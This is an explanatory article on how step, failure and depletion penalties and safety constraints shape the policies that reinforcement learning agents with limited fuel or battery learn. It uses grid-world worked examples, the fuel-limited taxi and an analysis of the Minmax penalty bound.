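# Penalties and safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents with limited resources

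## Grid worlds, rewards and limited resources

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions, learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. The agent may control a robot, a vehicle or a figure in a simulation. Many agents depend on a limited resource, such as battery charge, fuel or a budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists battery depletion and mission completion among the ways a drone's mission can end. An agent that only pursues rewards may take a dangerous shortcut or start a task without enough charge to finish it.

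Designers have two broad ways to prevent this: penalties, which subtract reward when something goes wrong, and constraints, which set limits that the agent's behaviour must meet. How do penalties affect the behaviour that an agent learns, and what do constraints add when combined with proofs that a trained agent meets them?

Grid worlds are a common setting for studying penalties and safety constraints. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a grid world as a two-dimensional board of cells on which the agent occupies one cell and can move to the four adjacent ones. They chose grid worlds because the learning problem is very simple and few other factors can confound the results. They also regard them as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated environment.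 However, good behaviour on a small board is only weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### The two-route example

This invented grid world is small enough to work out by hand. The agent chooses one of three routes at the start and follows it to the end. The short route leads to the goal in 4 moves, but on the last move the agent falls into a hole with probability 0.1. The long route leads to the goal safely in 10 moves. The third route leads straight into a hole one move from the start.

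Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. Each move subtracts *c* (0.5 by default), and a fall subtracts *F*. The agent receives the move penalty for all 4 moves of the short route, even when the last one ends in the hole. Each move also uses one unit of battery, and by default the battery has ample charge for every route.

The step penalty *c* is a small amount subtracted from the reward at every step. The failure penalty *F* is subtracted once if the task fails. Agents with limited resources often also face a depletion penalty, which is subtracted once when the fuel, battery or budget runs out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) gives an early example in which a taxi receives a reward of −1 for every move and −20 if it runs out of fuel before delivering its passenger.

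### States, policies and returns

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In the two-route example, the states are the cells. From the last cell of the short route, moving on leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the hole with probability 0.1.

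The outcome of each move can also be random. The frozen lake, a common benchmark, has 16 cells, four holes and slippery ice. In the version in Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, the agent moves in its chosen direction only 33% of the time and otherwise slides at a right angle to it.

A process is Markov if the next state depends only on the present state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a cell A from which an agent moves to cells B, C and D with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. These probabilities are the same however the agent reached A.

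A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One can draw it on a grid as an arrow in each cell. The two-route example has three policies without randomness, one for each choice at the start, and infinitely many random ones, such as choosing between the two routes by coin toss.

A run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. To keep the formulas uniform, theorists treat each ending as an absorbing state, in which every action leaves the agent where it is and brings no further reward or penalty.

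The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the agent aims to maximize the expected return. In the grid worlds of Leike and colleagues, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 50, so an agent that enters the goal on its twelfth step has a return of 38. In the two-route example, a successful run on the short route has a return of 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8.

Many formulations also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

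G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run may go on forever, while γ = 1 is acceptable when runs have a fixed maximum length. Discounting also favours the short route, even with no penalty for moving. With γ = 0.9, the goal's 10 points would be worth 7.29 at the end of the short route and 3.87 at the end of the long one. The two-route example therefore uses no discounting, so that only *c* can give the agent a reason to hurry.

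A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state onwards. The value of the last cell before the goal on the short route is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1*F* − 0.5, or 8.5 − 0.1*F*.

| Choice at the start | Moves | Probability of a fall | Expected return | With *c* = 0.5 and *F* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 0.1 | 9 − 4*c* − 0.1*F* | 7 |
| Long route | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10*c* | 5 |
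| Adjacent hole | 1 | 1 | −*c* − *F* | −0.5 |

An optimal policy is one whose value is the highest attainable in every state. Its value function V* satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′|s,a) + γV*(s′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Without a failure penalty, the optimal policy here is to take the short route, which ends in the hole in one run out of ten.

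With Q-learning, an agent can find an optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. After each move, it calculates a target by adding the reward it just received to γ times the largest entry for the next state. If the run is over, the target is the reward alone. The agent then moves the old entry a fraction of the way towards the target. Suppose the table starts at zero, the fraction is 0.1, *F* is 0, and the agent's first attempt at the last move of the short route succeeds. The target is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the entry rises to 0.95. A later fall gives a target of −0.5 and lowers the entry. If the fraction shrinks over many attempts, the entry settles at 8.5, and the entry one cell earlier settles at 8. The agent must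 also keep trying actions that currently look worse, or it may never learn what the long route is worth. When the table would be too large, a neural network replaces it. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) trained their agents this way in *COOL-MC*.

### Reward, cost and constraint

The agent maximises reward. A cost, in the technical sense, is a separate number that the environment outputs, for example 1 when the agent steps on a dangerous cell and 0 otherwise. A constraint limits this cost. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) its expected cost and *d* the limit, the agent has to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ *d*. A move cost, despite its name, is part of the reward.

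*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) separates reward from safety costs in a 10 by 10 grid where lava covers 20% of the cells. The agent earns a reward only at the goal. Its battery drains at every step, and it can stay in place to recharge. One cost is 1 when the agent touches lava, and another is 1 when its battery is below 10%. Both are otherwise 0, so the limit of 0.01 on each cost is a maximum rate of violation. The designer does not have to choose how much reward to subtract for a step onto lava.

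In the two-route example, we can treat a fall as a penalty or a constraint. A penalty lowers the expected return of the short route by 0.1*F*, which a large enough saving in moves can offset. A constraint that the probability of a fall be at most 0.05 rules out always taking the short route, however large the reward for reaching the goal.

Researchers disagree about whether a penalty can replace a constraint. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) propose a "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Gross objects that a reward function can penalise collisions, but that this only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. This objection is compatible with the hypothesis, since someone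 who accepts it can still agree that a penalty of a given size does not guarantee any particular collision rate. But Gross also holds that some safety requirements have no equivalent reward, which contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis.

In practice, a reward function may also leave out part of what its designer wants, and the omission cannot be detected from the return. Leike and colleagues therefore score their agents on a second function, hidden from the agents, that measures the desired behaviour, including safety. The fall-probability column in the two-route example serves the same purpose. It shows that when *F* = 0, the choice with the best return is not the safest one.

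### Why the fuel level belongs in the state

In the two-route example, the cell alone is an adequate state because an ample battery never changes what happens next. When a resource is scarce, the state must also include how much of it is left. Suppose a taxi carrying its last passenger is six squares from the destination and three from a gas station. With 9 units of fuel it should drive to the destination, but with 4 it should turn back to refuel. A policy based only on the taxi's square and passenger has to choose the same action in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

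The Markov property fails too if the state records only the taxi's square, because the outcome of a move also depends on how many actions the taxi has taken since it last refuelled. A move with one unit of fuel left empties the tank and ends the run, while the same move with five units left does not. Sutton and Barto describe the Markov property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", so the remedy is to add the fuel level to the state.

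Pardo and colleagues measured the harm of hiding the remaining time from an agent, which is similar to hiding the level of a resource that cannot be replenished. Their grid has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move earns −1, staying in place earns nothing, and each run stops after 3 steps. They trained two agents by Q-learning and included the remaining time in the state of only one. That agent went to the closest goal when it had enough time and otherwise stayed put. The other always set off for the closest goal, even when it could not reach it in time.

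The learning targets cause this. The agent without a clock starts from a random cell, and its runs appear to stop by chance after one step in three, so it values each cell at two thirds of the discounted value of its best neighbour. A cell next to the larger goal has a learned value of 49. With a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formula gives a value of about 12 for a cell four moves from that goal. The true value of that cell is 0, because no agent can make four moves in three steps.

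The optimal policy in that grid does not require a clock, so the lack of one does harm only by confusing training. Their second problem has an optimal policy that no agent could follow without a clock. The agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and then −1 for every further step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the final step. An agent that cannot tell which step is last can do no better than always wait, and further training will not help it.

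Dietterich ran into the same obstacle with the refuelling taxi. The MAXQ method divides a task into subtasks, such as driving to a given square, and saves memory by ignoring whatever is irrelevant to each. The way to a square should not depend on the fuel level, but the driving subtask cannot simply ignore it, because the −20 arrives on whichever move empties the tank and a table without the fuel level cannot consistently predict that move. Dietterich therefore has the programmer split the reward so that the driving subtask receives only the −1 per move, while the top level, which decides when to refuel, receives the −20. The driving subtask can then ignore the fuel level, but the top level still needs it.

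An agent that cannot observe its resource level can sometimes infer it from memory. For example, a taxi without a fuel gauge can count its actions since the last refill if its tank always fills to the same level. The state can also record the level coarsely, provided the coarse reading still determines the probabilities of what happens next. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot whose state is only a battery reading of "high" or "low". The robot earns a reward of 1 for each can. If it searches at "low", it may drain the battery and need rescuing, which gives a reward of −3. The model is an MDP because it assigns fixed outcome probabilities to each reading. A real battery that drains steadily would fit this assumption poorly, since a robot that has searched for an hour at "high" is closer to "low" than one that has just recharged.

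### The taxi with a fuel tank

Gross and colleagues introduced a larger grid world, the taxi, with COOL-MC, a tool for training agents and checking them against formal requirements. It has published training and verification results. Gross uses it again under the name "Transporter". The two are the same environment, because the taxi example in the *COOL-MC* documentation uses a model file called "transporter", with the same tank and number of jobs.

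The taxi drives on a 5 by 5 grid, picking up passengers at one location and dropping them off at another. It has six actions: a move in each of the four compass directions, a pick-up and a drop-off. The tank holds 10 units of fuel, and every action outside the gas station uses one unit. Leaving the station refills the tank. Running out of fuel ends the run. After each completed job, a new passenger appears at random at one of several set locations, and the run ends successfully after two jobs.

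These numbers make fuel the central difficulty. A single job from the start position uses the whole tank, so the taxi has to refuel at least twice to complete both. The state includes the fuel level, the taxi's position, the passenger's location and destination, whether the passenger is on board and how many jobs are done. The full model has 8,576 states on a board of 25 cells. Fuel also works differently than in Dietterich's version, where the taxi refuels through a separate action and only moves use fuel. Here a pick-up or drop-off also uses a unit, so a taxi that reaches its passenger's destination with an empty tank has already failed.

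## How move costs and penalties change the learned policy

In the two-route example, the agent takes the risky short route by default. Increasing the failure penalty *F* makes it favour the long route, and increasing the move cost *c* makes it favour the short route again. Comparing the expected returns of the two routes gives the exact point at which the agent switches.

### Three regimes in the two-route example

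The short route saves 6 moves, which are worth 6*c*. In exchange, the agent accepts a 0.1 chance of a fall. A fall costs 10 + *F* compared with reaching the goal, because the agent misses the goal's 10 points and also loses *F*. It therefore prefers the short route when

6*c* > 0.1(10 + *F*), or *F* < 60*c* − 10.

At *c* = 0.5, the agent takes the risk as long as *F* is below 20. At exactly 20 both routes are worth 5, and above 20 the long route is better.

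The third choice, the hole next to the start, only becomes attractive when moves are expensive. It saves 3 moves compared with the short route but makes the fall certain, so the agent gives up at once when

3*c* > 0.9(10 + *F*), or *F* < 10*c*/3 − 10.

At *c* = 0.5 the agent never gives up, however low the failure penalty *F* is. At *c* = 6 it gives up if *F* is below 10, takes the short route if *F* is between 10 and 350, and takes the long route above 350. With *F* = 0, entering the hole returns −6, the short route −15 and the long route −50. Giving up is then optimal under the rewards the designer set, although it is probably not what the designer intended.

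Both conditions compare 10 + *F* with a multiple of *c*, so the ratio of the two decides everything:

| (10 + *F*)/*c* | Best choice | Probability of a fall | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3⅓ | Adjacent hole | 1 | *c* = 6, *F* = 5 |
| 3⅓ to 60 | Short route | 0.1 | *c* = 0.5, *F* = 0 |
| Above 60 | Long route | 0 | *c* = 0.5, *F* = 25 |

Whether a failure penalty of 20 is large enough therefore depends on the move cost. Designers often add a move cost to stop an agent from dawdling, but it also makes the agent more willing to take risks. If *c* rises from 0.5 to 1, the failure penalty needed for the safe route rises from 20 to 50. If *c* is below 1/6, six moves subtract fewer points than the agent expects to lose from a 0.1 chance of missing the goal's 10 points, so it takes the long route without any failure penalty. The next section gives a general formula for a sufficient penalty.

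The optimal policy changes abruptly at the threshold. With *F* = 19 an optimal agent falls in 10% of runs, and with *F* = 21 it never falls. It is indifferent between the two routes only at exactly *F* = 20. A fall rate of, say, 5% requires mixing the routes, so a penalty is a poor way to obtain it (see "Limits on expected cost").

These thresholds describe optimal policies, and a learned policy can differ from the optimal one when two choices are nearly equal. With *F* = 19, the average return is 5.1 on the short route and 5 on the long route. A single run on the short route returns either 8 or −21, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The agent would need about 7,600 runs on the short route to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.1, the difference between the two averages. After fewer runs, an unlucky series of falls may well leave it on the long route. With *F* = 21, a lucky series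 may leave it on the short route.

Some benchmarks include giving up as an explicit action. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) adapts a standard taxi environment without a fuel tank, in which each step earns −1, a delivery earns 20 and an illegal pick-up or drop-off earns −10. It adds a "skip" action that takes the taxi to an absorbing state. If skipping carries no penalty, it is better than any delivery that takes more than 21 steps, ignoring the slight discounting. The benchmark also varies the step penalty between versions of the environment. A step penalty of 2 would lower that threshold to 11 steps.

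### How discounting changes the thresholds

Discounting shrinks later penalties as well as the goal's reward. With γ = 0.9, the fourth move of the short route counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 of its nominal value at the start. The two expected returns become:

- short route: 0.729(9 − 0.1*F*) − 3.439*c*
- long route: 3.874 − 6.513*c*

At *c* = 0.5, the short route is worth 4.84 − 0.0729*F* and the long route 0.62, so the threshold rises from 20 to about 58. The table shows the failure penalty above which the agent takes the long route, for three discount factors:

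| Move cost | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | none needed | 37 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 58 |
| 6 | 350 | 343 | 290 |

At γ = 0.9, even if moves are free, the six-move delay outweighs the risk of a fall unless *F* exceeds 37. When moves are expensive, however, discounting lowers the threshold for *F* because it also shrinks the cost of the extra moves at the end of the long route. The two effects balance at a move cost of about 2.6.

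Discounting reduces the weight of distant hazards the most. At γ = 0.9, a penalty on the agent's twentieth move counts for only 13.5% of its nominal value, so a failure penalty of 20 has the effect of 2.7. Gao (2021) explains in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of university lecture notes, that a factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance at each step that there is no next step. If a robot might stop operating at any moment, it is reasonable to give less weight to a fall twenty moves away. If the designer chose the factor only to keep the sums finite or to speed up learning, the learned policy will give too little weight to the danger. Designers should therefore choose the discount factor before they set the penalty.

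### Changes to the reward that leave the policy alone

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy. A goal reward of 100, a move cost of 5 and a failure penalty of 200 lead to the same decisions as 10, 0.5 and 20, because every return is ten times larger and the policies keep the same ranking. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, so a designer who confuses costs with rewards trains the agent toward the worst policy.

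Adding a constant to the reward of every step can change the agent's behaviour if the agent can influence how long a run lasts. Suppose the designer of the two-route example adds 0.4 to every step, with *F* = 0, which reduces the move cost from 0.5 to 0.1. The short route gains 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points and is now worth 8.6, while the long route gains 10 × 0.4 = 4 points and is worth 9. The agent therefore switches to the long, safe route, although the designer has not changed any penalty.

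In a grid world, a constant added to the reward at every step can change the learned policy, because the agent stops receiving it when the run ends. A positive constant gives the agent a reason to stay in the run, and a negative one gives it a reason to leave by the nearest exit. The constant would not affect which policy is best if all runs had the same length, or if the task never ended, where a constant *k* adds *k*/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of every policy.

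Designers may still want to add rewards to guide the agent during training, a practice known as reward shaping. This can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the added reward and identified a form that is safe. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

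γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The extra rewards cancel when one adds them up over a run. For a run of three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If all states that end a run have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the run started, so it changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. With γ = 1, an agent also gains nothing by looping back to its starting state, because its gains and losses along the way cancel.

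In the two-route example, a natural potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal. The start has a potential of −4, the cells on the short route have −3, −2 and −1, and the cells on the long route run from −9 to −1. The goal and both holes have 0. Each move along the short route then earns a bonus of 1, for a total of 4. On the long route, the first move loses 5 because it takes the agent from −4 to −9, and the remaining nine moves earn 1 each, also for a total of 4. An agent that walks straight into the adjacent hole receives 4 as well. If the designer gave the bonuses but left out the loss of 5, the long route would earn 9 and the short route 4, and the policy would change.

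A designer can easily forget to set the potential to 0 at every ending. For example, a designer who measures distance on the board might give the hole at the end of the short route a potential of −1 because it is one cell from the goal. A run that ends in the hole would then receive one point less than a run that reaches the goal, which has the same effect as raising *F* by 1.

Potential-based shaping affects how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with its Q-values set to the potentials. The potentials therefore serve as the designer's first guess at the value of each state, which the agent corrects through experience.

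A failure penalty cannot be potential-based. From the last cell of the short route, the agent reaches either the goal or the hole. Both have a potential of 0, so a potential-based reward for that move is the same in both cases, while a failure penalty has to distinguish between them. A failure penalty is meant to change the policy, but no general theorem rules out side effects. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any addition that is not potential-based may make the agent's policy suboptimal for the original reward, unless one knows more about the MDP.

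In a particular MDP, many other changes may be harmless. In the two-route example with *c* = 0.5, any failure penalty below 20 leaves the policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The two results are compatible because the 1999 result concerns additions that are safe for any transition probabilities.

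### The 4 by 3 grid world

The best-known example of how move costs change a policy comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. Gao's lecture notes use a version on a grid with 3 rows and 4 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner. The bottom right corner is worth +1 and the cell above it is worth −1, and both end the run. A wall occupies the second cell of the middle row. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips at a right angle to either side with probability 0.1 each. If it hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is.

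This grid has no separate failure penalty. The two exits always differ by 2 points, and only the reward for each step varies. Gao describes the optimal policy for five cases. The table lists these as move costs and includes the probability that a run from the start ends on −1, which follows from the policy and the slip probabilities.

| Move cost | Optimal behaviour | Probability of ending on −1 |
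|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 cell | At least 0.79 |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Takes the shortest way to +1, even past the −1 cell | 0.027 |
| 0.04 | Returns to the safer bottom route from anywhere in the top row | 0.014 |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Avoids every risk of slipping into −1 | 0 |
| Below 0 (each step earns a reward) | Avoids both exits and never finishes | 0 |

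From the start, the agent can reach +1 in five moves either along the top and down past the −1 cell, or down the left side and along the bottom. For all costs from 0 to 0.4278 in the table, it moves down first because that route is safer and just as short. The policies differ in what the agent does after a slip. At a cost of 0.0850, the policy changes in the cell to the right of the start, where the agent can go back and take the bottom route in six moves or continue past the −1 cell in four. Both options are worth about 0.30 at that cost.

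At a move cost of 0.04, some of these decisions are close. In the third cell of the top row, Gao calculates a value of 0.651 for moving left, away from danger, and 0.632 for moving down, past the −1 cell. Neither value subtracts the cost of the move itself, which is the same for both. A modest increase in the move cost is enough to reverse the order.

Under the most cautious policy, an agent in the cell directly to the left of −1 moves left into the wall. It stays in place with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each, so it needs five moves on average to leave the cell. Moving down would take little more than one move on average, but the agent would have about a one in nine chance of slipping into the −1 cell first. At a move cost of 0.02, five moves subtract only 0.1 points, so waiting is better than taking that risk.

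Gao notes that the five cases are not exhaustive, and in a University of Waterloo exercise, students look for the policy changes between costs of 0.5 and 1.6. One occurs at about 0.73, above which the agent sets off along the top row, where a slip into the −1 cell at least ends the run early. Just above this boundary, the agent ends on −1 in 19% of runs. The reward for the bad exit has not changed, but it deters the agent much less because the cost of each further move is so high.

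### When running out is cheaper than finishing

A depletion penalty has the same weakness. If an empty battery ends the run, it also ends the move costs. Let *D* be the depletion penalty, and suppose that an agent on its way to the goal has *m* moves left when its battery dies. It loses *D* and the goal's 10 points but saves *m* × *c*. Running out is therefore better than finishing when

*D* < *mc* − 10.

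Suppose the battery in the two-route example holds 5 units, so it dies halfway along the long route. At *c* = 6, the five remaining moves would cost 30. The agent's return is −30 − *D* if the battery dies and −50 if the agent reaches the goal, so if it could charge the battery before setting off, it would do so only if *D* were above 20. At *c* = 0.5, the same five moves would cost only 2.5, so finishing is better even without a depletion penalty.

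The failure penalty and the depletion penalty also affect each other. With the same battery of 5 units and *c* = 0.5, only the short route reaches the goal. Its expected return is 7 − 0.1*F*, given a 0.1 chance of falling into the hole, while the long route returns −2.5 − *D*. Without a depletion penalty, an agent with *F* above 95 gets a higher expected return from the long route, so it chooses that route and runs out of battery halfway in every run. With *D* = 20, the same happens when *F* is above 295. A designer who raises the failure penalty for extra safety may therefore get an agent that avoids the hole but never reaches the goal. Whether this is acceptable depends on the task, because a stranded warehouse robot is a nuisance, but a stranded drone may fall on someone.

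### The taxi's published reward

The published reward function for the taxi of Gross and colleagues has four cases:

| Situation | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The taxi drops its passenger at the destination | 0 |
| The taxi picks up a passenger | 21 |
| Any other action with a passenger on board | 21 + distance to the destination |
| Any other action without a passenger | 21 + distance to the passenger |

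The distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the taxi and its target. Gross and colleagues print these numbers as positive values under the heading "Reward", but their trained taxis have negative scores. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) prints the same function with minus signs. The COOL-MC documentation also states that agents receive penalties unless the user switches to rewards. The numbers are probably positive because the taxi model is written in PRISM, which uses the word "rewards" for costs as well (PRISM, *Costs and rewards*). If the taxi maximised these positive numbers, it would earn at least 21 points for almost every action and so have an incentive to avoid finishing.

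The distance term subtracts points at every step for being far from the target, so it resembles shaping but is not potential-based. A potential-based term would subtract points when the taxi moved away from its target and return them when it came back. Under the distance term, a six-action detour to a gas station, at an average distance of 4 from the passenger, permanently loses the taxi 6 × 25 = 150 points.

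More importantly, the function contains no positive reward for completing a job and no penalty for running out of fuel. Completing a job only stops the losses, and so does running out of fuel. On a 5 by 5 grid the distance is at most 8, so an action loses at most 29 points. A taxi that starts with a full tank of 10 units and avoids the gas station runs out of fuel after ten actions and loses at most 290 points. If it stays close to its target, it loses little more than 210.

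Gross and colleagues trained two taxi policies, which scored −1,472.55 and −1,220.49. Under the published reward, both do far worse than a taxi that drives around until its tank is empty. The second does about four times worse, even though Gross and colleagues verified that it runs out of fuel with probability 0 and completes both jobs with probability 1.

A later policy narrows the gap but does not close it. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses the same reward function, states that the run ends when the fuel runs out, and reports an average of −615 over 100 episodes. At 21 to 29 points per action, that is 21 to 29 actions, a plausible length for two jobs with two stops for fuel. Discounting does not explain the discrepancy. Gross and colleagues used a factor of 0.99, which at most reduces the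 loss from running out of fuel from 290 to 277. A run of 26 actions that loses 615 points in equal steps would still lose about 540 after discounting.

The most likely explanation is that the training environment penalises an empty tank in a way that the published function omits. The reported scores of the first two policies support this. Each score is the best average over any 100 consecutive training episodes, and training began with entirely random actions. A taxi that acts at random will usually run out of fuel early, perhaps after a lucky refill or two. If those episodes had lost only a few hundred points each, the best average would probably have been much better than −1,220.

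The way COOL-MC selects policies could also help explain why the saved taxi behaves well, but not why the best training score is so low. With the documented training command for the taxi, the tool periodically computes the probability that the current policy completes two jobs, and it saves the policy only if this probability has increased. A saved policy can therefore be one that refuels reliably, even if another policy had a higher return.

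A taxi that loses 615 points by finishing would do better to finish than to run out of fuel only if the penalty for an empty tank were at least 325 points, or about 400 if the taxi can run out close to its target. Neither the three papers nor the COOL-MC documentation lists such a penalty. The documentation does mention a penalty for choosing an unavailable action and a default limit of 100 steps per run. If the taxi kept losing 21 points per step until that limit after its tank was empty, it would lose 1,890 points over the remaining 90 steps, which would act as a large depletion penalty. But this would contradict Gross and Spieker, who state that the run ends when the tank is empty. It is therefore unclear how the training scored an empty tank. A taxi rebuilt from the published function alone can be expected to learn to run out of fuel as quickly as it can.

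## How large a failure penalty must be

The threshold of 20 in the two-route example came from comparing the returns of all three routes. A designer who could do this for a real task would already know the best policy and would not need to train an agent. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a sufficient penalty that depends only on a few broad properties of the environment. They call it the Minmax penalty.

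### The Minmax penalty

Their setting is an undiscounted MDP in which every run must end in an absorbing state, and some of these states are unsafe. They call a policy safe if, from every state, no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. That probability can still be high. In the two-route example, if the long route did not exist, the short route would count as safe despite its 0.1 chance of a fall.

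The formula uses two quantities:

- **Controllability (*C*)** measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, one takes the difference between their probabilities of a safe ending, from the state where that difference is largest. *C* is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.
- **Diameter (*D*)** is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all states and policies.

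If all ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state must be below

min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) *D* / *C*).

In the two-route example, the probabilities of a safe ending are 0.9, 1 and 0. The closest two differ by 0.1, so *C* is 0.1. The long route makes *D* equal to 10. The rewards are −0.5 for an ordinary move and 9.5 for the final move into the goal, so the formula gives (−0.5 − 9.5) × 10 / 0.1 = −1,000. The −1,000 replaces the −0.5 for the fatal move, so *F* would have to be about 1,000, or 50 times the actual threshold.

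A penalty above the bound works because a riskier policy's only possible advantage is higher ordinary rewards. At most, the riskier policy earns R_max and the safest policy earns R_min on each of *D* steps, a gain of (R_max − R_min) × *D*. But from at least one state, the riskier policy's probability of ending in an unsafe state is higher by at least *C*. If the penalty times *C* exceeds the largest possible gain, the risk is never worth taking. In the two-route example, the largest possible gain is 100 and *C* is 0.1, so the bound is 1,000. The actual gain is much smaller. Leaving out the reward for the fatal move, the short route earns 7.05 on average and the long route earns 5, so a penalty above 2.05 / 0.1 = 20.5 on that move is enough. This corresponds to the earlier *F* of 20.

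The formula also does not account for the move cost, *c*. Raising *c* lowers R_min and R_max by the same amount, so the result remains 1,000 for every move cost up to 10. Over that range, the failure penalty the agent actually needs rises from 0 to 590.

The definition of *C*, taken literally, fails whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as when there is a second safe route. *C* is then 0, and the formula gives an infinite penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their example by counting only the "relevant" policies. The argument above still works if *C* covers only pairs of policies whose safety differs.

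### A chain of four states

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states, s₀ to s₃. The agent starts in s₀, the goal is s₃ and the unsafe state is s₁. In s₀, action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1 − *p* and to s₁ with probability *p*. Action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From s₂, either action leads to the goal with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise leaves the agent in s₂. Each transition gives a reward of −1 until the run ends, after which the reward is 0.

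When *p* is 0, the agent needs two moves to reach the goal and only one to reach the unsafe state. If entering s₁ gives the ordinary reward of −1, the agent goes there because that run is shorter. It heads for the goal only if the penalty for s₁ exceeds 2. The formula also gives 2, since *C* is 1, *D* is 2 and the rewards range from −1 to 0.

With random transitions, the formula's result differs from the actual threshold. For *p* below 0.5, *D* is still 2 and *C* is 1 − 2*p*, so the formula gives 2/(1 − 2*p*). Comparing the returns of the two actions gives an actual threshold of (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

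| *p* | *C* | Penalty from the formula | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.82 |

As *p* approaches 0.5, the two actions become almost equally dangerous and the formula's penalty grows without limit, but the penalty needed never exceeds 3. When *p* is near 0.5, choosing a₁ makes the agent only slightly safer and the run only slightly longer.

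### Are smaller penalties unsafe?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state the converse: if the penalty is smaller than the bound, the optimal policy is unsafe for every reward function. This is false in the chain at *p* = 0.1, where a penalty of 2.2 is below the bound of 2.5 but the optimal policy is safe. When they left *D* out of the formula, which halves the penalty in this chain, they also found that the optimal policies were still safe for *p* close to 0.5. They call this "perhaps unexpected", but it is a counterexample to their theorem. In the two-route example, an agent with a move cost below 1/6 takes the safe route even without a failure penalty.

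The proof of the converse contains a sign error. One step reverses the sign of (R_min − R_max) *D* / *C* but leaves the rest of the inequality unchanged, and the final contradiction depends on this reversal.

A penalty below the bound can even keep the optimal policy safe for every reward function in the same range. In the two-route example, the worst case is a reward of 9.5 for every safe move on the short route and −0.5 for every move on the long one. The short route then gains 42.05 points, so any penalty above 420.5 is enough for every reward function in the range. This is less than half the penalty the formula gives.

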